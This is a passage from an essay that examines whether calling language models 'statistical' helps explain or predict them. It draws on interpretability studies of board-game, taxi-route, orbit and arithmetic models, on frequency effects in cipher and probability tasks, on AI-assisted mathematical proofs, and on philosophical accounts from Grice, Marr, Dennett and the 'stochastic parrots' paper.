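A method can combine many partial rules and still be a procedure. The network trained on modular addition also added up partial answers, one for each frequency, and together these gave the right answer to nearly every sum. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, some rules fail to fire on problems they should cover. The way these models receive numbers may partly explain this. Each number in the experiments was a single token, so the models had no separate digits to line up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that split numbers into digits might work differently.

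### A board inside Othello-GPT

Board games allow a similar test of whether a model tracks a changing situation. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Because a disc can change color many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

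Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. They left out every game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games. Beckmann and Queloz report that a probe could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They add that when the researchers changed a disc's color in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

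This probe was itself a small neural network, and simple linear probes had done badly, so the probe may have worked out the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes succeed almost perfectly if they classify squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model seems to represent the board from the point of view of the player about to move, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players.

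But Othello-GPT also relies on heuristics. Lin and colleagues (2024) found local rules in it, such as one that updates particular squares only if someone plays A4 while certain neighboring squares are occupied. Some units track how far the game has progressed and favor moves that are common at that stage. Late in the game, the model appears to depend less on its internal representation of the board. So the network can maintain and use an accurate board while many small rules carry out much of its computation.

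### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is an easier test than it appears, because a model can do well with no information about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are seldom full.

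They therefore devised stricter tests and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with slight variations, and a third from random walks. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting point and destination, and nearly all of its predicted turns were legal.

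Two taxis that reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways. The paper's compression test measured whether the models treated such pairs alike. A perfect score is 1. The shortest-route model scored 0.10, the varied one 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50.

They also forced the taxis to take detours. At each step, with a probability of 1%, they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and with a probability of 10%, it fell to 6%. Detours affected the random-walk model much less, and 51% of its routes were still valid at a probability of 75%. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding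 random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so random mistakes alone didn't explain the errors in the model's map.

Large language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often gave different answers about what could follow from two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible.

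Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. For intersections left out when they fitted the probes, they could also read where a legal turn would lead in 89.2% of cases. To test whether the model uses this map, they changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they used random intersections instead.

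On this account, the model's map is accurate, but the model sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. The network represents 4,516 intersections mostly in 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection gets weaker. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

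This reply is convincing for the random-walk model, although a score of 0.69 is still far from perfect. It fails for the other two models. By the same measure, only 12.7% of intersections could be read reliably in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the one trained on varied routes. Both had learned to track the direction of the destination, which is a useful heuristic but doesn't replace a map. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that a model can give nearly perfect directions without a coherent map, as the model with the best directions shows most clearly.

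The difference seems to come mainly from the training data. Shortest routes rarely include an awkward turn, so a model can predict them well without learning what happens after one. Random walks include many awkward turns.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on 20 billion tokens of planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. To test whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, they fitted the trained model to many small, artificial data sets and observed which functions it tended to learn. A model that has learned Newton's mechanics should favor functions that obey it. However, gravitational force did not emerge in the model's internal representations.

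Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace this failure partly to the way the model received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. The positions 1.000 and 1.015, measured in units of the distance from Earth to the Sun, fall into neighboring intervals, but the network starts with unrelated vectors for them. After training, the vectors still gave only a rough map of space, which made it hard to calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

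Liu, Sanborn and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler's description of orbits would suggest. With a very short history, it learned to represent forces. Newton's law needs only the last two positions, because over a short time step Δ*t*

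next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

and the acceleration follows from the current distance to the Sun.

A model that hasn't learned Newton's law may therefore still have learned a regularity much deeper than a list of common positions. An ellipse is the correct path for a single planet around a star, but it doesn't explain the motion and would be of little help if a second massive planet came close. The reply also shows how much help the network needed. The researchers knew which law they were looking for and limited the network's history to suit that law.

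### A mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz's general account fits most of these findings. They call a large language model a "motley mix of mechanisms", in which memorized text, shallow heuristics and compact procedures all operate in parallel. A large network has room for many mechanisms, so there is little pressure during training to settle on one per task. The output combines the results of many mechanisms that vary greatly in competence and rarely interact.

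Recalling even a simple fact can involve several mechanisms. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, including football. A separate path from the name raises basketball's score and suppresses the alternatives.

More systematic evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, who distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on the same stored associations for everything it does.

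A model may also have a good procedure for a task and still make mistakes because other mechanisms interfere. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of syllogisms, which found a circuit that handles logical form correctly. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are "institutions" than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override their heuristics and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They conclude that a model's success on a task doesn't show that it used the mechanism we would trust.

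Whether a set of heuristics is statistical or computational depends on how the rules combine and how many the task needs. Suppose one rule adds 2 to the score of every answer that ends in 5, and another adds 2 to every answer near 92. Then 95 scores 4 and 94 scores 2. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so 95 is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as 94. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, adds weighted evidence in the same way, with weights fitted to data, so combining rules like this is statistical in that respect.

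The rules in this vote do not record how often 95 followed "36 + 59". One depends on the last digit of the sum, which the network has to calculate. A table of one-digit sums has 100 entries, but it gives the last digit for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and for any larger numbers. The number of range rules, by contrast, grows with the size of the sums. If each rule covers an interval of about 30, a model needs about seven for sums up to 200 and more than 60 for sums up to 2,000. By this measure, the last-digit path is close to a procedure and the rough-size path is closer to a table, and Claude needs both to get 95.

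## Does calling models statistical help to predict where they succeed and fail?

Few users can look inside a model, but anyone can check its answers, so calling models statistical would be useful if it helped people predict the models' mistakes. People who use the word usually expect models to do better with common material than with rare material, and they have largely been right. Many also expect that models can only recombine what they trained on, but that is very hard to defend after the mathematics of 2026.

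### Decoding a simple cipher

Language models learn by autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the earlier ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this to predict where the models would do well or badly, then tested the predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that if predicting internet text shaped the models, the models should do better on tasks that are common in such text. The models should also do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

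One of the tasks was decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People on internet forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. Both models were much better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 2, although the method is the same. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbles such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

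Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the team asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not.

These predictions are impressive because a person who can decode one message can usually decode another. But McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for the models than others, not that the models can't handle them. A table of phrases would contain almost none of those jumbles, so something other than stored phrases must have produced the 13% of answers that were correct.

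### Reasoning models and newer tests

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked models to decode single words written in a shift cipher, writing out each letter as they went. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% for strings like "xcbrouw" to 70% for words like "mariner". Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, then recovered as the shift approached 25. A noisy procedure that moves letters in whichever direction is shorter would give this pattern. A shift of 13 should then be the hardest, but accuracy jumped there, presumably because that cipher is common online.

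GPT-4 sometimes worked out the right letters and then wrote a different word. For example, it might decode S, T, A, Z and answer "STAY". With a shift of 4, it got all the letters right for 21 of 100 improbable words, but gave the wrong final answer for 14 of those. This tendency often helped with probable words, where GPT-4 gave the right answer after a faulty decoding in 34 of 100 cases, compared with one in 100 for improbable words. When the researchers replaced letters with numbers, which turned the task into a series of small sums, GPT-4 was nearly perfect. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorization with a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning.

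In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The rarity of a task affected o1 much less than it had affected earlier models. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately as from the first letters, though it used far more tokens to do so. The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the tasks were harder. If all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

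Many of the old tests are now too easy to be informative. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) prompted models to reason step by step and tested them on all 25 shifts. Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of the words, GPT-4o 80%, and OpenAI's o3-mini between 94% and 98%, depending on how much reasoning it did. The test used only probable words, so the results don't show whether the gap between probable and improbable answers has closed. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way, so this test can't show whether they find rare cases harder.

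Models still do better on familiar problems when the questions are harder. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without written reasoning. On average, the models solved 96% of 50 textbook probability problems but only 59% of 20 counterintuitive ones. They were nearly perfect on most famous paradoxes, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised the problems.

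One of these was a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door with a goat behind it. Switching to the remaining door then wins the car two times out of three. In the variant, there are two sheep and a car. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other, and the host happens to reveal the ordinary one. There are three equally likely cases:

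- The contestant picked the wanted sheep. The host must reveal the ordinary one.
- The contestant picked the ordinary sheep. The host can't reveal it.
- The contestant picked the car. The host reveals the ordinary sheep half of the time.

The wanted sheep is therefore behind the contestant's door with probability 1/(1 + 0 + 1/2) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the answer to the original puzzle.

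Avena and colleagues conclude that current models aren't genuine probabilistic reasoners. That seems too strong, since there were only 20 problems, chosen because they mislead people, and the best model solved 84%. But the wrong answers to the Monty Hall variant are what one would expect from a system that relies on familiar patterns.

### Counting words in the training data

The cipher studies estimated what was common online. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) were able to count it in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, because they used models whose training text is public. They asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to add and multiply small numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications and 88% of additions right overall. Its accuracy on multiplication was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the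 numbers than for the rarest tenth, and on addition the gap was 17 points. Razeghi and colleagues wrote that such a correlation between frequency and accuracy "should not happen if the model is performing reasoning".

Memorization is a plausible explanation for the multiplication results, since the model mostly failed on rare numbers. The same model, GPT-J, also did worse on rare numbers when adding, but Kantamneni and Tegmark later found that it represents numbers on a helix and probably adds by rotation, which is close to a general method. Some of the gap between common and rare numbers may also arise because round numbers such as 20 are both common and easy to calculate with.

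Frequency also affects the form of what a model learns. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For some of these, a single formula approximates how the model gets from its representation *s* of the subject to its representation *o* of the answer:

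*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

The same table of numbers *W* and list *b* work for Miles Davis and the trumpet and for Cat Stevens and the guitar. The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit one musician's representation so that the model named another musician's instrument.

How well the formula worked correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subjects and answers occurred together in the training text. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo, it worked almost perfectly once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo. More data thus went with a simpler rule that covers many pairs, whereas a model that only stored counts should simply have stored more of them.

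In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the frequencies to test their effect. They trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but their corpus mentions France about three times as often. Early in training, the models picked the more common name, which is a reasonable guess because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. Later they picked whichever country came first or last in the question. Finally, they picked the larger country, provided that such comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training data.

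When Chan and colleagues made all countries about equally common, the early preference for common names weakened and the models learned sooner to compare areas. With ordinary text, the models still did better at the end of training when the correct answer was the more common name. The researchers inferred these strategies from the models' answers, not their activations, and the small models may have memorized some comparisons. They found the same order of phases in OLMo-2 with 32 billion weights, though they couldn't vary its training data.

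### Why frequency can affect a genuine procedure

Razeghi and colleagues assumed that a system that has learned to reason should do equally well with common and rare terms. That is true of a pocket calculator, but a network has to learn each part of a procedure from examples, and it gets more practice with some parts than with others. Suppose a model decodes a seven-letter word one letter at a time. If it gets each letter right 99% of the time, it gets the whole word right 93% of the time (0.99⁷). If less practice lowers its accuracy on each letter to 95%, the same procedure gets only 70% of words right.

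Probable answers have a further advantage, which McCoy and colleagues explained with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

A cipher has only one right answer, so the last term matters only if the decoding is uncertain. Suppose the right answer is "STAZ" and the decoding favors it over "STAY" by 9 to 1, but "STAY" is 1,000 times as common in text. The odds are then 1,000 to 9 in favor of "STAY". If the decoding instead favors "STAZ" by 100,000 to 1, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of "STAZ". A better decoding procedure therefore reduces the influence of frequency without removing the preference for common words, which may be why the effect is weaker in reasoning models and returns on harder tasks.

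A model can also have a good procedure and not use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this in terms of how often a cue in the prompt went with each task in the training data:

(times the cue occurred with this task) / (times the cue occurred with any task)

If 98 of 100 texts about a host and three doors recommend switching, the doors alone are strong evidence for switching, even when other details of the prompt call for a different answer. The experiments in *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) fit this account. Models answered questions about tables, some of which contradicted well-known facts. GPT-5.4-Mini was as accurate with the false tables as with the true ones when it only had to read one cell, but it lost 10 percentage points on questions that required more steps and 19 on the hardest ones.

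Frequency effects are therefore evidence that a model's procedure is unreliable, not that it has no procedure. Accuracy on rare cases, such as GPT-4's 13% on the jumbled messages, is more informative than the gap in accuracy between common and rare cases.

### Proofs that nobody had written

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) draw bolder conclusions from the statistical description. They hold that models can "remix, rephrase, and build on the data" but are limited by it, and may fail in truly novel situations or on complex logical puzzles. They suggest that when a model outperforms people, it may have been trained on many similar examples.

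In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains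 a completely new construction.

No training text contained these proofs, so the models can't have been repeating them. The proofs do recombine known definitions and rules of logic, as does every proof by a human mathematician. In that sense, the claim that models "only recombine" doesn't predict any failure. If the claim means that models can only rearrange existing arguments, Moshkovitz's judgment of the Unique Games proof contradicts it.

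These two successes are not isolated. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which a system might find just by trying many cases, made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, a slightly smaller share than among human results.

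People and proof checkers contributed to this success. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because they worked together, the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. OpenAI's models have sometimes needed less help. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, one of them solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026.

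A checker helps by catching small errors before they ruin a long argument. One version of the Riemann proof is 76,000 lines long. A system that gets each line of such a proof right 99.9% of the time has about a 10⁻³³ chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake. If a checker rejects each bad line immediately and the system tries again, it needs only about 76 extra attempts. But the checker doesn't supply the ideas. Even with only two options per line, there would be 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs, too many to search blindly, so the system or the people guiding it must be very good at choosing what to try.

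Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so we can't tell from the proofs whether the models used general procedures, a huge number of heuristics, or a mixture, as Claude does when it adds numbers. The results also don't show what models can achieve by learning from text alone, since current models learn by reinforcement learning as well.

### Which inferences hold

The predictions that came true compare some kinds of problem with others. If a model makes mistakes, it is likely to make more of them when the task is rare, the correct answer is improbable, or the problem is an altered version of a famous one. Its wrong answers are also likely to resemble familiar ones. This is useful to know when giving a model a standard problem with one detail changed.

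These predictions assume only that training fitted the model to a sample, which is the weakest sense of "statistical", so their success doesn't support the stronger claim that networks learn frequencies. Calling a model statistical also doesn't help predict how large an effect will be or how long it will last. GPT-4's accuracy on the least probable cipher messages was 13%, and about a year later o1's was 47%. Predictions that a model can't do something at all have fared worst, because they depend on what the network computes and not just on how it was trained.

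## If "statistical" is true of a network, how can it still mislead?

People who predicted that language models could never do anything new usually started from the true premise that training had fitted the models to data. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how true statements can lead listeners to false beliefs. In one of his examples, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Readers assume that the professor would have praised the student's philosophy if there were anything to praise, so they conclude that the student is no good at it. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature.

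Speakers can disown an implicature because they never stated it. Emily Bender (2026) gives an example in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture at the University of Washington. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and a friend says yes. When the first person takes this as a recommendation to bring the umbrella, the friend replies, "I didn't say that."

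The sentence "It's a statistical model of text" can mislead in the same way. Suppose a teacher asks whether a chatbot can solve a problem that isn't in its training data, and someone replies with this sentence. The teacher will probably take it as a no, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant. But if a lonely user asks whether the chatbot loves him, the same reply is a good warning not to take its declarations at face value. So whether the word misleads depends partly on the question.

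Calling a network "just statistical" is a stronger claim than calling it "statistical". "The model is statistical, and it has learned to add" sounds fine, but inserting "just" before "statistical" makes it sound like a contradiction. "Just" rules something out, but speakers seldom specify what. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this habit "Justaism" and ask critics to name the capacity that the models supposedly lack. A LessWrong post, *against llm reductionism*, lists beliefs that such statements encourage, including that models rely purely on rote memorization and that nothing sophisticated goes on inside them. Experiments can test both beliefs, and the small transformers that learned modular addition are counterexamples to the first.

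### Hammers and strings

Many "just" statements rely on what Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because one can also describe its operations in simpler, less flattering terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) adds that one could describe people as "just being selected to pass on their genes".

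Some arguments of this form are valid, but they need evidence that a system of the kind described is "inherently incapable" of the capacity, as a passage quoted in the same work puts it. For example, a trigram model can't match "are" to "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet are", because its context is only two words. The description is enough to prove this limitation without an experiment. "It predicts the next token" proves much less, because it applies to the trigram model and to every transformer. If even one next-token predictor has a capacity, the description alone can't rule that capacity out for the others.

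But exposing the fallacy doesn't show that a model has the capacity. Neurons fire during a seizure as well as during a chess game, so a true description of the parts doesn't settle what the whole can do. Millière and Buckner accept this, and say the important question is whether a model's operations, "when appropriately organized", carry out the same processes as a mind. Answering it requires examining how the operations are organized. The charge of fallacy also doesn't apply to critics who present evidence of failure, such as the linguists who report that models accept ungrammatical strings.

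### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one system can be described. An addition problem illustrates them well.

| Level | Question | A pupil adding 36 and 59 on paper | Claude 3.5 Haiku adding them without written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why? | Finding the sum, to finish an exercise | Finding the sum, which predicts the next token |
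| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, add the tens | Estimate the rough size, work out the last digit separately, combine them |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | A brain, a hand, pencil and paper | Chips that multiply large arrays of numbers |

In Marr's framework, "computational" refers to the problem a system solves. Most people who say that a network "computes" mean the steps it takes, which belong to the algorithmic level.

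In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Matthew Kelly argues that the popular description of language models as "pattern matching" fits the training objective fairly well but explains almost nothing about the algorithm, so it is "true at the wrong explanatory level". He compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is correct but doesn't explain why rivers form the drainage systems they do.

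This diagnosis is mostly right, though Kelly treats the computational level as more settled than it is. He says these systems are clearly there to predict the next token. But for the prompt "36 + 59 =", "finds the sum" answers Marr's first question equally well, and arguably better if developers have rewarded the model for correct solutions. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends defining each capacity by its inputs and outputs. Factual recall, for example, is the capacity to produce an attribute ("Paris") when given a subject ("France") and a relationship ("capital"). A single network can have many such capacities.

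The same framework also describes the opposite mistake, in which researchers credit a model with a capacity that its design rules out. In the even process, for example, a transformer can't keep track of a block of 1s longer than its context, however well it does on shorter ones.

Success at one level also doesn't settle what happens at another. Futrell and Mahowald report that several commentators on their work used Marr's levels to make this point. Matching people's behavior doesn't show that a model processes sentences as people do. In the table, the pupil and Claude both get 95, by different methods. Saying that Claude "adds" correctly describes the problem it solved, but a listener who pictures it carrying the one is wrong about the steps.

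### When is a higher-level description worth having?

A description may be useless even if nothing rules it out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns" that a pattern is real if someone who knows about it can describe or predict the data more briefly than by listing every detail, even if the description contains some errors.

Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, it will have moved 100 cells diagonally after 400 steps, and we can predict this without updating any cells. The rule for individual cells completely describes what happens, but making the same prediction without the concept of a glider takes far more work.

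The test also applies to language models' arithmetic. Suppose someone records a model's answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and all the answers lie between 0 and 198. Each answer takes about 7.6 bits to write down, so the full list takes about 76,000 bits. One can instead write "it adds" and list only the mistakes, at about 21 bits each (13.3 to identify the sum and 7.6 for the wrong answer). Llama 3.1 8B was right 98% of the time, so its list has 200 mistakes and takes about 4,200 bits. GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, so its list has 1,950 mistakes and takes about 41,000 bits. "It adds" therefore shortens the description of Llama's behavior by more than 90% and the description of GPT-J's by a little under half.

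So "it adds" describes a real pattern in both models, though a much cleaner one in Llama. The description would pass the same test if the model looked up every answer in a table, because the test as applied here covers only behavior. To claim a real pattern inside the network, researchers have to find a short description of its activations that also predicts what happens when they change those activations.

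Some higher-level descriptions don't fit everything a network does. The network trained on taxis' shortest routes gives nearly perfect directions, which fits the description "it has a map of Manhattan", but its failures after detours do not. The weaker description "it heads for the destination" predicts those failures better.

Futrell and Mahowald apply Dennett's idea to grammar. They think linguists have discovered many of the most important real patterns of language, and that anyone who wants to explain how a brain or a language model handles sentences must use linguists' concepts or reinvent them. They contrast this view with the pessimism of some AI researchers, including Hinton, who once remarked that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

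Hinton's warning is fair, since a real pattern might exist for verb agreement and not for pedestrians. The same data may also contain several real patterns. Futrell and Mahowald consider language models compatible with generative linguistics, which explains sentences by abstract structures, but also a success for rival theories, which explain language by patterns of use. Dennett's test can therefore show that a description, including "statistical", is worth having without showing that it is the only good one. N-gram rules, for example, captured more than half of a small model's predictions on children's stories, so they are a real pattern in its behavior too.

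### What "stochastic parrot" meant

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of the statistical description. Most of the paper is about the risks of ever larger language models, such as prejudice in their training text. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

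"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives two separate arguments. The first is that language models have no access to meaning, because languages pair forms with meanings and the training data contain only the forms. The second is that readers will find beliefs and intentions in text that has none behind it. People understand one another by guessing at what a speaker believes and intends, and they do this automatically with any text in a language they know. Given a question about a Russian mercenary group, for example, GPT-3 wrote more questions and detailed answers, including a biography of the group's leader. Bender and her co-authors call such text "seemingly coherent" because coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

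The argument about readers holds up well. It depends on human psychology, so it would apply even to a model that carried out perfect algorithms. The argument about data is weaker. The paper states that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and that it couldn't be, given what the training data left out. But Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, and researchers found a representation of the board in its activations that affected its predictions. This shows that one can't rule out a world model merely because the training data consist of symbols, though it doesn't prove that language models have one, since an Othello board is far simpler than the world.

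"Haphazardly stitching together" is a claim about how networks work, and as a general description it doesn't fit what researchers have since found inside them. The claim had some support in 2021. The paper cites studies in which models such as BERT did worse once researchers removed accidental clues from tests of understanding. It also grants that what these models learn about linguistic structure is an interesting question.

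Margaret Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, each published a post about the phrase in 2026. Mitchell's is titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot" and Bender's "Stochastic parrots: frequently unasked questions". The original definition covered language models, not AI in general. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) went through the passage containing it sentence by sentence because he had become unsure how the paper's claims compare with what people say about them. He takes a stochastic parrot to be a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability, and says this may be narrower than the original claim.

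An obvious objection to the paper is that language models' training data are full of people sharing thoughts with readers. Salvaggio replies that text preserves the surface of this activity but not the intent. He finds it hardest to accept the paper's claim that generated text has no basis in a model of the reader's state of mind, because developers now use people's feedback to adjust their systems to an imagined reader. He reads the phrase as mainly about intention and responsibility, which makes it easier to defend but useless for predicting whether a model will get a sum right.

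Bender's lecture deals with another use of the phrase, the retort "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She uses it to introduce the topic of dehumanization. She worries that people who defend machines this way end up with a poorer picture of human beings. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that the phrase was a way "to make vivid" that these systems don't understand. *In defense of stochastic parrots* points out that "stochastic" is an ordinary statistical term. A single poker hand is random, but many deals follow a definite distribution. That is true, but listeners are more likely to draw their conclusions from the word "parrot".

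### The case for keeping the word

The practical reasons for saying "statistical" are better than the arguments from training data. The word discourages people from reading a mind into fluent text. It also directs attention to the data, which someone who thinks of a chatbot as a reasoner may forget to ask about. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* cites findings that BERT associated phrases about people with disabilities with negative sentiment and that GPT-2's training data contained 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites. Both reasons hold even if the network has learned procedures, since a system can have an excellent method for adding and still repeat a prejudice.

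Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, propose replacements for words that suggest a mind, such as "output" for "answer", "chatbots are good for" for "chatbots are good at", and "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence". They accept that some of these are clunky, but think that slowing down to consider what a system does may be a benefit. Many of the replacements, like "output", don't specify a mechanism, so they are unlikely to suggest something false about it.

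Bender and Inie prefer "undesirable output" to "hallucination" partly because, they argue, desirable and undesirable outputs don't fundamentally differ within the system, only for the people who interpret them. The same network does produce both by the same kind of calculation, but researchers can sometimes measure a difference. For example, in the random-walk taxi network, illegal turns tended to come after a weak internal signal for the taxi's position. A vocabulary that treats all outputs alike would make such a difference harder to notice.

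In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes statistical approaches as algorithms that extract patterns from training data and use them to provide outputs for inputs that weren't in the data. The network that learned modular addition fits this definition. Readers who infer from "statistical" that a model can only repeat its examples are therefore contradicting the definition.

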